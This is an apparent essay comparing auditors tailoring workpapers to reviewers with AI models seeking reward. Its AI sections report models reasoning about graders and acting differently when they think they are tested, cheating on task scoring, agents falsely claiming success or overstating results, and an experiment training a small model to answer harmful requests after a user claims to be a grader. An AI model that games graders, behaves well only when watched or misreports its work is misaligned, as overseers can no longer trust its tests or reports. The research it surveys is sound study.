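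The results fit this expectation. In the choice between loops and comprehensions, the grader gap, averaged over the three opposing parties, rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, which Redwood had judged to have learned hacking less thoroughly, it rose only from 2 points to 15. The difference between the original models' gaps suggests that reward-seeking on this task varies a good deal between models, even without training in hacking.

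### Thinking about the test

Researchers can also search a model's chain of thought for signs that it is thinking about its grader. Doing so is easier than training dozens of copies, but it misses cases. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints reasoned about a grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at a grader in 39% to 42%.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied the reasoning itself over the same stretch of o3's training. They borrowed the word "metagaming" from tabletop games, where it means choosing a move using knowledge from outside the game. In an AI model, it means reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the situation described in the task. It counts as metagaming even if the model is wrong about how anyone will judge its work.

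Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. During a part of training that included no alignment tasks, the share of alignment-test samples in which the model remarked that it seemed to be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Such remarks stayed at zero on capability tests. Metagaming, a broader category that an AI monitor identified by reading the model's reasoning, increased on both kinds of test.

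On one of the alignment tests, metagaming increased steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so the model was not simply writing more about everything. The increase also depended on the stakes. When the researchers told the model in a question-answering test that a score above a certain threshold would stop its deployment, its remarks about being evaluated became more common as training went on. There was no such increase when they told it that a score below the threshold would stop deployment.

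More metagaming did not reliably come with worse behavior. In one test, the model had to copy out its private survey answers for a safety board. It reasoned about oversight more and more, but its rate of misconduct ended close to where it started. The researchers found no cases of the model taking on a malicious personality, and successful reward hacking remained very rare during this part of training.

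Later alignment training had uneven effects. Between the late checkpoint and the released o3, the share of samples with metagaming fell from 62.1% to 58.3% on one test, rose from 23.5% to 54.5% on another and fell from 54.9% to 2.7% on a third, where misconduct also nearly disappeared. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had acquired better reasons for behaving well or had stopped writing down its old reasons.

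Metagaming was rare in ordinary use. Human reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of recent internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample from ChatGPT. These figures can't be used to compare the two products because they come from different models and use different units. They also exclude any metagaming reasoning that the models did not write down. But these limitations are far too small to explain why metagaming was so much more common in the alignment tests. The main reason is probably that those tests put a model in situations where it has some reason to wonder about oversight.

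### Whether metagaming matters

Critics have objected that metagaming may be ordinary, harmless reasoning, and that its definition depends on the requester's intent, which a model can't see. Suppose two people write the same programming request. One thinks the model should ignore how its work will be graded, while the other thinks doing a good job includes considering how someone will judge it. To work out whether grading is part of the task, the model has to reason about who might have written the request and why, and that reasoning already looks like metagaming.

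In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's examples, a test question showed the model a piece of text and asked whether the text was "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior." It is hard to see how a model could answer this without thinking about oversight.

People also reason this way. A student who knows that wrong answers lose marks will leave some questions blank, and few teachers would call that dishonest. Rich, Solomon and Trotman considered much stylization in auditing harmless for similar reasons.

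Schoen and Nitishinskaya agree with part of this. They write that metagaming "does not in itself cause harm" and describe it as useful for a wide range of purposes. They worry that a model may behave well in a test because it has noticed that it is being tested, which would make its good results a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere. This concern does not depend on an exact definition of metagaming, but it does require evidence that a belief about the grader changed what the model did. A count of remarks can't provide that evidence.

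The grader gap can show whether a model acts on what it believes the grader rewards, at least on the tasks where researchers measure it. The result can differ from what a measure of how much the model reasons about its grader would suggest. A metagaming model may think about its grader at length and then do what the user asked, and a reward-seeking model may never mention a grader.

Critics also point out that people use these models every day for work that nobody scores, and mostly get what they asked for. A model that treated every request as an exam would be much less useful. This is a good argument against the idea that current models always pursue reward, but Højmark and colleagues don't claim this. They say a model may seek reward on one kind of task and not on another, and they chose programming because developers train models on it so heavily.

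### Newer models

Anthropic has looked for grader awareness in newer models by examining their internal activity as well as their reasoning. A monitor detected signs of it in about 5% of the training episodes sampled for Claude Opus 4.8, including some where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Højmark and colleagues report this from the company's system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models.

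Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's internal activity differed between training tasks that were easier and harder to exploit, and that this difference grew during training. When the company suppressed the model's internal representation of a grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. Digital Applied (2026), a website that summarized the Fable 5 system card, reports that the model had hidden awareness of grading in about 24% of episodes and actively exploited it in about 6%. These figures apply only to programming tasks with a high risk of gaming the grader, so the difference from Opus 4.8's 5% does not show that awareness increased fivefold.

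Greater awareness has not come with worse behavior overall. Anthropic rates Mythos 5, which the same system card covers, as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in its tests of behavior. Similarly, Anthropic reports in the Claude Sonnet 5 system card that the model remarked on being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models, but improved on Sonnet 4.6 in most measures of alignment and was markedly less sycophantic. The published scores could mean that Sonnet 5 is better behaved in general, that it behaves better when it notices a test, or some of both.

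For OpenAI's newer models, the evidence comes more from behavior. METR, a research organization that tests advanced AI systems, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. According to Højmark and colleagues, METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software setup. This shows that the model exploited the scoring of those tasks, but finding out how it would respond if it believed the grader rewarded something else would take an experiment like the one on o3.

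Models may respond to a human audience as well as to a grader. *user awareness in frontier models* varied the user's identity on tasks where it should not have affected Claude's answer. When the user was a prominent figure in AI, Claude was 1.5 percentage points less confident that it could solve hard problems, and it graded other assistants' answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. These shifts are tiny compared with the honesty results for o3. Both were toward greater caution, the same direction in which auditors shifted when they did not know what their manager wanted.

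*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, November 2026) describes a side experiment in which the researchers trained the small model gpt-oss-20b to answer requests it would normally refuse, but only if the user first claimed to be a grader who wanted full answers. Before this training, the model gave no harmful answers, with or without the claim. Afterward, it gave harmful answers to 96% of the test requests with the claim and to fewer than 1% without it.

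A paraphrase of the claim also worked, so the model had learned more than its exact wording. In 94% of the harmful cases, the model cited the grader's wishes in its reasoning as a reason to answer. But those wishes had no influence on the model until training rewarded it for acting on them. Khursheed and colleagues ran this training only once, on one small model, and chose the rewards to produce the behavior. The experiment shows that training can teach a model to defer to someone who claims to be its grader, but not how often ordinary training does so.

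### What moves an auditor and what moves a model

Auditors who agree with a manager to protect their own pay, promotion prospects or reputation have an ordinary motive. That motive would weaken at once if the firm no longer had that manager appraise them.

A model has no salary and can't save or spend reward. After training there may be no reward, but the behavior that training rewarded remains. A deployed model can therefore flatter its user without expecting to gain anything.

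Training can leave a model with at least two kinds of behavior, one of which is a fixed habit. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes how a model can learn to agree with people more when it is trained on scores from an automated judge that rates answers for supportiveness and treats validating the user as a sign of it. Human raters' preference for agreement can have much the same effect. Such a habit doesn't depend on the model's beliefs about the judge, so it would add little to the grader gap. The invented model that nearly always wrote double quotes had a gap of zero for the same reason.

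The other kind is flexible. The late o3 checkpoint changed its behavior when its beliefs about the grader changed, as an auditor might after moving to a new manager. "Motive" is therefore a more natural word for what guided it, but the experiment can't show whether the model valued the grader's approval for itself or as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues leave this distinction out of their definition because the two motives would look the same whenever a grader was present.

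A model may also have learned different behavior for different graders. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* reports that pushing a model's internal activity toward the idea of automated grading made it less aligned. Pushing it toward the idea of a human grader made warm words such as "thoughtful" and "insightful" more likely. This may be because human raters have tended to reward warmth while programs reward only a passing result, though the model could also have picked up these associations from ordinary text.

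Auditors form habits too. An auditor who has spent years under managers who trust their clients may keep accepting clients' explanations after those managers leave, even with nothing to gain from it. The difference between auditors and models still matters in practice. A firm can change an auditor's incentives by changing who writes the appraisal. Telling a deployed model that nobody is scoring it may change behavior that depends on its beliefs about a grader, but a fixed habit is likely to persist until the developer retrains the model.

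## How the written record is framed for the reviewer

Auditors write up the evidence they have gathered and interpreted in a file, and most later readers will know the evidence only from that file. The file can mislead them by leaving out something that matters, or by including all the important facts but arranging them so that some look minor. It can also contain a false statement, such as a record of a test that nobody did.

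A false statement is plainly misconduct. Leaving out contrary information that the auditor identified on a significant issue breaks the PCAOB's documentation rules. Emphasis is mostly a matter of judgment, so it gives an honest preparer the most room to please a reviewer.

### What seniors put in the file

Ricchiute (1998), in *Evidence, Memory, and Causal Order in a Complex Audit Decision Task*, reproduced the two stages of a going-concern judgment. In the first, an audit senior decided whether there was substantial doubt about the client's survival and then documented the evidence. In the second, an audit partner made the final decision from that documentation. The seniors' decisions biased which evidence they later recognized.

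A senior who has decided that the client will survive might not recognize that the loss of a large customer was in the case, and so leave it out. The senior might also "recognize" a reassuring fact that was never there, and so put a false statement in the file without intending to deceive.

In Ricchiute's 1999 study, *The effect of audit seniors' decisions on working paper documentation and on partners' decisions*, seniors who had the same evidence recorded different items in their workpapers depending on their conclusion. A senior's own conclusion was enough to change the record, whereas in Duh and colleagues' 2016 experiment, auditors' lists of evidence followed their manager's opinion.

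A partner can reason carefully from such a file and still go wrong. Suppose a case contains six facts that favor survival, each multiplying the odds of survival by 1.5, and six that favor failure, each dividing them by 1.5. Someone who sees all 12 should think survival and failure equally likely. But a senior who expects survival records all six favorable facts and only three of the others. If the partner takes the file as complete, the odds become 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, which is a 77% chance of survival. If the senior expected failure and made the opposite selection, the partner would put the chance at 23%.

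The partner in this example also reads the senior's conclusion and may take the file as independent support for it. But the conclusion determined what went into the file, so the partner would be counting the senior's opinion twice. The PCAOB's rule about contrary information offers limited protection, because a senior who has forgotten a fact doesn't know there is anything to add.

Auditors sometimes document inconvenient evidence. In *Justification of Decisions in Auditing* (1995), Koonce, Anderson and Marchant studied the memos in which auditors justify an audit plan after management has explained an unexpected change in the accounts. Some auditors received evidence that supported management's explanation, some received evidence inconsistent with it, and some received none. Auditors were more likely to mention the evidence they received if it was inconsistent with the explanation than if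 it supported it.

Auditors with inconsistent evidence or none also wrote more justifications than those with supporting evidence. A long memo may therefore mean the auditor lacked supporting evidence, though a reviewer could easily take its length as a sign of thorough work. Koonce and colleagues found that the review process affected the justifications too.

These auditors reported contrary evidence, while Duh's auditors with a trusting manager listed almost none. One possible reason is that evidence against an explanation is hard to overlook when it is presented as a reply to that explanation. Duh's auditors had to make their own connection between a fall in market share and the possibility of false sales, which made the fall easier to miss or to treat as irrelevant.

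Writing a file that suits its reader also takes skill. Psychologists use "tacit knowledge" to mean practical know-how that people pick up from experience, such as how to handle a superior. *The Role of Tacit Knowledge in Auditor Expertise and Human Capital Development* cites Shankar and Tan (2006) as evidence that this knowledge improves auditors' performance on tasks that involve dealing with other people. Shankar (2005), in *The joint influence of accountability and preparers' tacit managerial knowledge*, studied tacit knowledge together with technical knowledge, task complexity, and whether the reviewer shared the preparer's preferences.

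If stylizing a file for the reviewer takes skill, the preparers who do it best may be among the most capable people on the team. A reviewer would then have trouble telling good work from good presentation, because the same people would often produce both.

### One set of facts, three memos

A justification memo is a preparer's written argument for a conclusion. Audit firms can tell staff which form to use. A supporting memo contains evidence for the conclusion, while a balanced memo contains the important evidence on both sides. A component memo also covers both sides, but takes the subject part by part.

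Suppose an auditor has to judge whether a wholesaler's controls would prevent fraud, and finds six strengths and two weaknesses. The strengths are that staff sign a code of conduct every year, the audit committee meets quarterly, new accounting staff have professional qualifications, managers compare spending with the budget every month, departments have written job descriptions, and the company checks applicants' references. The weaknesses are that the warehouse manager both counts the stock and enters the counts in the ledger, and that the finance director twice told staff to skip approval for a purchase.

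| Form | What the auditor might write |
|---|---|
| Supporting | The controls are unlikely to prevent fraud. The warehouse manager counts the stock and also records the counts. The finance director bypassed purchase approval twice. |
| Balanced | Strengths: staff sign a code of conduct every year, and the audit committee meets quarterly. Weaknesses: the warehouse manager counts the stock and also records the counts, and the finance director bypassed purchase approval twice. |
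| Component | Integrity: staff sign a code of conduct every year; the finance director bypassed purchase approval twice. Competence: new accounting staff have professional qualifications. Audit committee: it meets quarterly. Management style: managers compare spending with the budget every month. Structure: departments have written job descriptions. Responsibility: the warehouse manager counts the stock and also records the counts. Hiring: the company checks references. |

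Every memo is accurate and includes both weaknesses, but the weaknesses make up all the evidence in the supporting memo, half in the balanced memo and a quarter in the component memo. An auditor who wanted to approve the controls could also write a supporting memo from the six strengths alone without making a false statement.

*The Effects of Alternative Justification Memos on the Judgments of Audit Reviewees and Reviewers* (Agoglia, Kida and Hanno, 2003) compared different forms of justification memo using a detailed case about a real client that had experienced fraud. Auditors who wrote component memos, with no restriction on the evidence they could include, thought the client's controls were more likely to prevent fraud than did auditors who wrote the other kinds. The memo's form also affected reviewers' judgments.

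The researchers' explanation is that going through a client part by part draws attention to its strengths when most of the evidence is positive. Even a client with ongoing fraud can have more good controls than bad ones, because a thief needs only one or two weaknesses, such as a gap that lets the same person remove inventory and then change the record of it.

*The Effect of Fraud Assessment Documentation Structure on Auditors' Ability to Identify Control Weaknesses* (Agoglia, Beaudoin and Tsakumis, 2006) is a more detailed follow-up that uses an updated version of the case. Its participants were 108 auditors from large international firms, with each preparer paired with a reviewer. The preparers, mostly audit seniors, read 126 pieces of evidence and documented their assessment in one of the three forms. They then rated ten risk factors from 1 (highly likely to be a problem) to 10 (highly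 unlikely).

Two people who worked on the actual audit had identified four of the ten factors as serious weaknesses, and three other audit partners agreed. The weaknesses were management's attitude toward overriding controls, its oversight of the controls, the protection of assets, and the separation of duties among key staff. The table gives averages for the 18 pairs who used each form.

| | Supporting | Balanced | Component |
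|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence items the preparer recorded | 21.0 | 27.9 | 51.9 |
| Positive items among them | 7.9 | 14.6 | 33.4 |
| Preparer's rating of the four weaknesses | 3.89 | 3.94 | 5.61 |
| Distance from the expert partners' ratings | 1.69 | 1.64 | 2.89 |
| Reviewer's rating of the four weaknesses | 4.04 | 3.92 | 4.60 |

Preparers who wrote component memos rated the weaknesses as clearly less serious, and their ratings were further from the experts'. All three groups rated the client's six strengths similarly, so these preparers were not more lenient about everything.

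Subtracting the positive items from the totals leaves about 19 items in the average component memo and about 13 in each of the other kinds. So the component preparers seem to have written down more of the bad news but worried about it less. Agoglia and colleagues attribute this to dilution, in which each piece of evidence gets less weight as the total grows. An inspector who looked only for omissions would probably rate the component files best of the three.

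The researchers assigned the memo's form at random, and preparers gave their ratings after writing, so the form must have affected the ratings. Nobody had told these preparers what the reviewer wanted. A preparer who knew this and could choose the form might pick the one that leads to the answer the reviewer wants, and could then be persuaded by their own memo.

The good results for supporting memos may depend on the case, because the client did have serious weaknesses and most of what these preparers recorded was negative. An auditor who leaned toward the wrong conclusion would use a supporting memo to collect evidence for it, as the wholesaler's six strengths illustrate. Balanced memos did about as well here and would at least require that auditor to look for evidence against the conclusion.

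Among the reviewers, the differences were much smaller and could easily have been chance (p = 0.40). Experienced reviewers corrected more for the component form. But the reviewers had the same full information about the client as the preparers. Reviewers on a real audit depend much more on the file, so the experiment may understate the harm of the component form.

Agoglia, Hatfield and Brazel (2006), in *The effects of audit review format on the quality of workpaper documentation and reviewer judgments*, compared electronic with face-to-face review. They concluded that the choice of format affected reviewers' judgments because it changed the workpapers that preparers wrote.

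An early experiment by Ricchiute found that the order of the workpapers affected partners' going-concern decisions, and his 1998 experiments found the same for the order in which seniors arranged the evidence. Suppose a client lost its main customer, ran short of cash and then missed a loan payment. A senior could file these facts under sales, cash and debt, leaving the partner to connect them, or could put the same facts in causal order, so that they read as the story of a failing company.

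A preparer can also take advantage of how closely the reviewer is likely to read. Fargher and colleagues found that review hours varied with the reviewer's style and attitude to detail, the time pressure, and the size of the company. A hurried reviewer is more likely to miss a remark near the end of a long memo, but the file will still show that the preparer disclosed it.

### Starting from last year's text

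Many audit firms use workpapers with the previous year's evidence and ratings already filled in. This makes files more consistent across audits, but it also means that last year's answers stand unless the auditor changes them.

*Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors' Risk Assessment Accuracy* (Bonner and Majors, 2025) tested the effect on 111 staff auditors from several firms. The auditors read current facts about a client and rated 19 risk factors, 14 of which had changed since the previous year. Some used prefilled workpapers and others used blank ones, but both groups had the same information because everyone could look up last year's ratings and evidence in a separate file.

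Auditors with prefilled workpapers correctly identified fewer of the changes in risk, unless they also received special instructions about accuracy. An earlier experiment by Bonner, Majors and Ritter (2018) had the same result. Auditors who miss an increase in risk may do too little testing and fail to find a material misstatement, while those who miss a decrease waste time on tests they don't need.

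Auditors with prefilled workpapers were more accurate than those with blank ones on the five factors that had not changed. About three-quarters of the factors in the experiment had changed, which is probably far more than in a typical year for a stable company. Prefilled workpapers might therefore lead to fewer errors overall on many real audits, but the remaining errors would be concentrated where something had changed.

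Bonner and Majors propose three reasons why auditors keep the old ratings. Auditors may infer that the firm finds last year's answer acceptable when they are unsure. They may expect to regret a mistake less if it came from leaving a rating unchanged. And keeping the rating takes less effort, especially when the alternatives are as close as "medium-high" and "high." The auditors' beliefs and goals gave some support to the first and third reasons. The measures of regret had no significant effect, though they may not have measured regret well.

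Last year's text has already passed review, which also makes it attractive to a preparer who wants to satisfy a reviewer. The preparer would have to explain a new rating and might get review notes on it, but the old rating usually comes with an explanation that somebody accepted. The experiment didn't test this motive, which could make the default stronger on a real audit.

Prefilled text can also become false without anyone writing a false statement. For example, last year's auditor may have correctly written that the warehouse manager no longer had access to the stock ledger. If the company has since restored that access and this year's auditor leaves the sentence in place, the file now contains a false assurance signed by this year's auditor.

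Outsiders may find such errors hard to detect. Bonner and Majors point out that inspectors looking for missed information about a particular client might have to redo most of the risk assessment, which they don't have time to do.

### Files altered before an inspection

An inspector reads the file after the senior and the partner have accepted it, and an unfavorable opinion can cost the firm money. The inspector may ask why the file contains no evidence of an important test. Whether the auditors did the test and failed to record it or never did it at all, they have a reason to make the file look complete before the inspector sees it.

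Auditors may still add to a finished file if they date the additions, so the same sentence can be honest or deceptive. An auditor can legitimately add "We compared the stock count with the ledger" after doing the work, as long as the file shows when the sentence was added. Inserting it a year later and making it look original misleads the inspector, even if the comparison took place.

The PCAOB explained its rules on contradictory information and changes to the file when it adopted its documentation standard in 2004. It also discussed section 802 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after a series of corporate scandals. Section 802 made it a crime to destroy or falsify records to obstruct a federal investigation.

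Some auditors kept altering their files despite the rules. In an April 2016 alert, the PCAOB's staff warned that auditors who improperly changed files for an inspection could face disciplinary action. That December, the PCAOB fined Deloitte's Brazilian firm $8 million. The firm had issued materially false audit reports, and its staff had altered documents and given false testimony to cover up the problems.

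Staff at KPMG in the United States obtained confidential information about which of the firm's audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. They then revised some of the workpapers for those audits, after the firm had already issued its audit reports. In 2019, KPMG paid a $50 million penalty to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges over this conduct and over cheating on internal training exams.

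Enforcement cases show that experienced auditors at large firms have falsified records when they thought an outsider would judge them by those records. The experiments on memos and defaults could not have revealed this, because the participants had no reason to fear an inspection. The enforcement cases can't show how common such changes are, because regulators hear only about the ones that somebody discovers or reports.

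### What AI agents report about their own work

An AI agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. When it finishes, it usually writes a summary for the person who assigned the task. That person may have only a few minutes to check several hours of work, so the summary has much the same role as a justification memo.

Suppose a company asks an agent to invent a better way to train AI. The agent finds a change that brings a small gain but calls it a major advance in its write-up.

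A manager who reads only the write-up will overrate the work. If human researchers have already developed a much better method, the manager can compare the two results and see how small the agent's gain was. Research usually has no such result to compare against, and the person who assigned the task may not know how large a gain was possible.

An agent can overstate its results without writing anything false. Suppose instead that the agent tries 40 changes to the training method, none of which has any real effect. Each has a 5% chance of looking like a significant improvement by luck. The chance that at least one of them does is

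$$1 - 0.95^{40} \approx 0.87$$

If an agent makes 40 attempts and reports only the best result, its report will probably describe an improvement that doesn't exist, even if every number in it is correct. The agent could also mislead by emphasis, mentioning all 40 attempts but putting the best one in the first sentence and the rest in an appendix. Or it could make a false statement, such as writing that it repeated the best experiment five times when it ran it once.

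These differences affect how a reviewer can check the report. The software that runs an agent can automatically log every command, so a reviewer can check a claim about five repetitions against the log. The log can also reveal the 39 missing attempts, if the reviewer thinks to look for them, but it can't show whether a weak result belonged in the first sentence. An audit reviewer rarely has a similar log, because the preparer did the work and also wrote the record of it.

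When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published rates of false or overconfident reporting. It counted a response as deceptive if, for example, the model claimed to have completed a task that it had not. On impossible programming tasks, the rate was about 47% for the earlier model o3 and about 17% for GPT-5 with reasoning. In conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, the rate was 4.8% for o3 and 2.1% for GPT-5.

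The rates in ordinary use are lower at least partly because a model that succeeds has no failure to misreport. If a model fails at 10% of its tasks and falsely claims success in 2% of all its responses, it misreports one failure in five. The reader of a report needs to know the one-in-five figure, because honest reporting matters most when a task has failed. Both OpenAI models are now more than a year old, so the figures are a poor guide to how often current agents falsely claim success.

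Training can encourage overstatement much as it encourages sycophancy, because a grader who can't check a result may prefer a confident report of success to an admission of failure. Grading the agent's code with tests removes some of this incentive, but the agent's summary may not be scored, which leaves little pressure to make it accurate.

An overstated report can also affect the work that follows. Because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, an agent on a long task may have to continue from condensed notes on its progress. If it recorded that an untested component works, it may build on that component for hours. Like an auditor with prefilled workpapers, it starts from an earlier conclusion and won't recheck it unless something prompts it to.

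## What reviewers catch and what they miss

Reviewers can fail by passing work that contains an error or by rejecting sound work. A reviewer who becomes stricter will usually miss fewer errors but reject more sound work, so both rates are needed to judge how well a reviewer performs. Auditing researchers have mostly measured missed errors, by planting some in a file and counting how many the reviewers find. Researchers who study AI graders more often measure how much sound work is rejected as well.

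### How many planted errors auditors find

In *Coaching Today's Auditors*, 132 audit seniors at an international firm reviewed a staff auditor's search for unrecorded liabilities, which are bills a company owed at year-end but left out of its accounts. Auditors look for them by checking the invoices for payments made soon after year-end to see when the company incurred the costs.

The researchers had planted three errors in the file. The preparer had switched invoice details between items in the sample, failed to note that one expense belonged to two periods, and left out a payment large enough to require testing. On average, the seniors found 1.17 of the three errors, or 39%.

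The seniors had the invoices, and 96% had prepared or reviewed this kind of test before. The preparer did not appear to be trying to reassure anyone, since the file reported that the company had understated what it owed by $194,318, more than the team's limit of $150,000. But the 39% figure can't be used to estimate the share of errors auditors catch on real audits, because researchers tend to plant errors that are neither obvious nor impossible to find, and a manager would normally look at the file after the senior.

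Researchers sort errors in several ways, and the categories overlap. The examples in the table are illustrations from a search for unrecorded liabilities.

| Type of error | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | A slip in carrying out or recording the work | Copying the amount from the wrong invoice |
| Conceptual | A misunderstanding of the evidence or the accounting rules | Charging a two-year contract entirely to one year |
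| Classification | A wrong decision about one item in a sample | Treating a bill for December's work as a January cost |
| Conclusion | A wrong conclusion about the whole account | Deciding that the recorded debts are complete when they are not |
| Documentation | A missing or inadequate record of the work | Not explaining how the auditor chose the payments to test |

A documentation error may be harmless if the auditor did the work properly, but a conclusion error can put a false figure in the published accounts. The number of errors a reviewer finds is therefore a poor measure of the review's quality unless we also know which errors the reviewer missed.

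### Seniors, managers and experience

*Senior/Manager Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance* (Ramsay, 1994) found that managers were better at detecting conceptual errors and seniors were better at detecting mechanical ones. Seniors work more closely with the detailed testing, so they may have more practice at spotting a wrong figure, while managers have seen more clients and know better what an account should look like.

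Owhoso, Messier and Lynch (2002), in *Error Detection by Industry-Specialized Teams during Sequential Audit Review*, found the same division of labor between seniors and managers when they reviewed a client from the industry they specialized in. When they reviewed a client from another industry, they did less well, and seniors and managers differed much less. Knowing the client's industry seems to help more than rank alone.

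The evidence on other kinds of experience is mixed. In *Coaching Today's Auditors*, each additional year of audit experience raised a senior's odds of finding more errors by about 40%. But seniors who had already reviewed this kind of workpaper had odds about 60% lower than seniors with similar overall experience who had not. The researchers suggest that familiarity with the test may have made them overconfident. This result came from a side analysis and was only narrowly significant (p = 0.04), so it may not replicate in another sample.

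Agoglia and colleagues found the opposite in their experiment on fraud controls. Preparers who wrote component memos had rated the client's four serious weaknesses too leniently, at 5.6 on a scale where 1 meant a problem was highly likely. Reviewers of these memos averaged 5.0 if they had less experience evaluating such controls and 3.8 if they had more. Reviewers of the other kinds of memo averaged about 4.0, so the experienced reviewers seem to have fully corrected for the misleading format.

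These reviewers were mostly managers with almost nine years in auditing, while the seniors who searched for unrecorded liabilities had less than three. Experience with a task may help only once an auditor has enough of it to know where the task tends to go wrong. But each half of the comparison contained only about nine reviewers, and they had rated their own experience.

Some kinds of effort also affect what reviewers catch. In *Coaching Today's Auditors*, seniors whose comments did more to teach the preparer also found more errors and spent longer on the review. The researchers conclude that coaching improves detection. But a conscientious reviewer would probably coach more and find more errors anyway, and reviewers can only explain errors they have found.

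The researchers also told some seniors that the preparer would probably return the next year, expecting this to encourage coaching. Their statistical model links this expectation of return to better coaching, and through it to better error detection. But the raw averages show no benefit: seniors found 1.11 errors when they expected the preparer to return and 1.23 when they did not.

Reviewers might also check work less thoroughly when they know the preparer. Asare and McDaniel (1996), in *The effects of familiarity with the preparer and task complexity*, found that reviewers repeated more of the work of preparers they didn't know, but this didn't help them find more classification errors. Reviewers who knew the preparer found more conclusion errors on a complex task, but familiarity made no difference on a routine one.

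Reviewers who know a preparer may know where that person tends to go wrong. Or reviewers who didn't know the preparer may have spent so long rechecking individual items that they thought less about the overall conclusion. Both explanations fit the results and suggest that redoing a preparer's work is a poor substitute for asking whether the conclusion makes sense.

### What a second reviewer adds

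Most audit files go through more than one review, so a later reviewer may catch an error that the senior misses. The next review helps less if both reviewers miss the same things.

Suppose a file contains 100 errors, and two reviewers would each catch half of them working alone. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer catches 25 of the 50 errors that the first missed, and 25 remain. If their misses overlap more, the second reviewer might catch only 10 of those 50, leaving 40, despite being just as good when judged alone.

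Reviewers can miss the same errors even if they never talk to each other, because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose 50 of the errors are easy, so that each reviewer catches 90% of them, and 50 are hard, so that each catches 10%. Each reviewer still catches half of all the errors. The number that both reviewers miss is

$$50 \times 0.1^2 + 50 \times 0.9^2 = 0.5 + 40.5 = 41$$

Almost all the remaining errors are hard to catch. A third reviewer of the same kind would find only about five of them, even though that reviewer would find half the errors in a file no one had reviewed.

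Both reviewers will also miss anything the preparer left out of the file. And they may influence each other directly, such as when a manager reads quickly because a trusted senior has already signed.

Reviewers with different strengths can catch more errors together than independent ones. Suppose that half of 100 errors are mechanical and half are conceptual. The senior catches 80% of the mechanical errors and 20% of the conceptual ones, and the manager does the reverse. Each still catches half of all the errors, but only 16 get past both, because each kind leaves 50 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 8. Ramsay's results suggest that audit teams get some of this benefit, and Owhoso, Messier and Lynch's results suggest that teams lose part of it when they work outside their industry.

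### Whether reviewers notice stylization

Reviewers can sometimes tell that a preparer is trying to persuade them. Tan and Yip-Ow (2001), in *Are Reviewers' Judgements Influenced by Memo Structure and Conclusions*, had auditors review a memo about whether a client's major customer would pay its debt. In some versions the preparer concluded that the customer would pay, and in others that it would not. Half the versions were neutral, and the other half emphasized evidence for the preparer's conclusion and played down evidence against it. Reviewers relied less on the conclusion when the memo was slanted.

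A preparer who slants a memo to win over a reviewer may therefore weaken their own case. But these memos included the contrary evidence, even though they played it down, so reviewers could still notice it. A memo that left the evidence out might look neutral.

Reviewers can also make mistakes by discounting slanted memos, because a slanted memo can be right. An auditor who has checked thoroughly and found a strong case may write it up too enthusiastically. Suppose 90% of neutral memos and 80% of slanted ones reach the right conclusion. A reviewer is then correct to trust the slanted memos less, but rejecting all of them would overturn four right conclusions for every wrong one. Tan and Yip-Ow measured how much reviewers relied on a conclusion, so their experiment can't show whether the extra caution made reviewers' judgments more accurate.

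*Reviewers' responses to anticipated stylization attempts by preparers of audit workpapers* (Tan and Trotman, 2003) studied detection more directly. The preparers put different emphasis on avoiding conclusion errors and documentation errors, and the reviewers differed in rank and in how sensitive they were to stylization. Experienced reviewers have mental templates of what a file should contain, which could help or hinder their search for errors depending on their sensitivity to stylization.

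A senior might polish the records to please a manager known for strict documentation standards. If the manager realizes this, they might check the conclusion more carefully and find an error that a less suspicious reviewer would have missed. But they might also assume that the documentation is in order and miss an error there. Tan and Trotman concluded that simple comparisons between ranks are misleading, because a reviewer's performance also depends on what the preparer chose to emphasize.

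Many reviewers may not suspect that preparers tailor work to them. The auditors surveyed by Fargher and colleagues were less aware of their preparers doing this than of doing it themselves. Seniors and managers also differed in how they divided their time between forming an opinion and checking documentation, and in how far they responded to their own reviewers' preferences. A preparer who knows one reviewer's habits may therefore have to guess the next one's, so a second review may give some protection against a file tailored to the first reviewer.

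### Knowing that a preparer is biased

Reviewers may not correct for a preparer's bias even when they are told about it. Frank and Hoffman (2015) tested this with 119 audit managers and senior managers from two Big 4 firms, who averaged more than nine years' experience. Accounting Today's *Audit Reviews Don't Make Up for Personal Biases* describes the experiment.

The client made electronic components, and a competitor was developing a product that might be better and would cost about 20% less. The client's inventory might therefore be worth less than the accounts showed. Some managers reviewed a preparer's recommendation to leave the inventory's recorded value unchanged, and others reviewed a recommendation to write it down by $1.2 million. Half of each group also learned that the preparer had worked with the client's controller at another company and had strongly liked or disliked the controller.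 The table shows the average write-down that the reviewers themselves recommended.

| Preparer's recommendation | Reviewers who knew nothing about the preparer's feelings | Reviewers who knew about them |
|---|---|---|
| No write-down | $119,200 | $42,000 (preparer liked the controller) |
| $1.2 million write-down | $183,103 | $357,333 (preparer disliked the controller) |

Knowing about the preparers' feelings gave reviewers a reason to distrust them, but it made the reviewers follow the preparers' recommendations more closely. The two preparers' recommendations differed by $1.2 million. This difference changed the average write-down by about $64,000 (5% of the gap) among reviewers who didn't know about the preparers' feelings, and by about $315,000 (26%) among those who did.

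The reviewers probably knew that preparers could be biased. Frank and Hoffman separately asked 40 experienced auditors whether a preparer's feelings about a client could distort the preparer's judgment. All but two saw at least some chance, and 27 put the chance at 50% or more.

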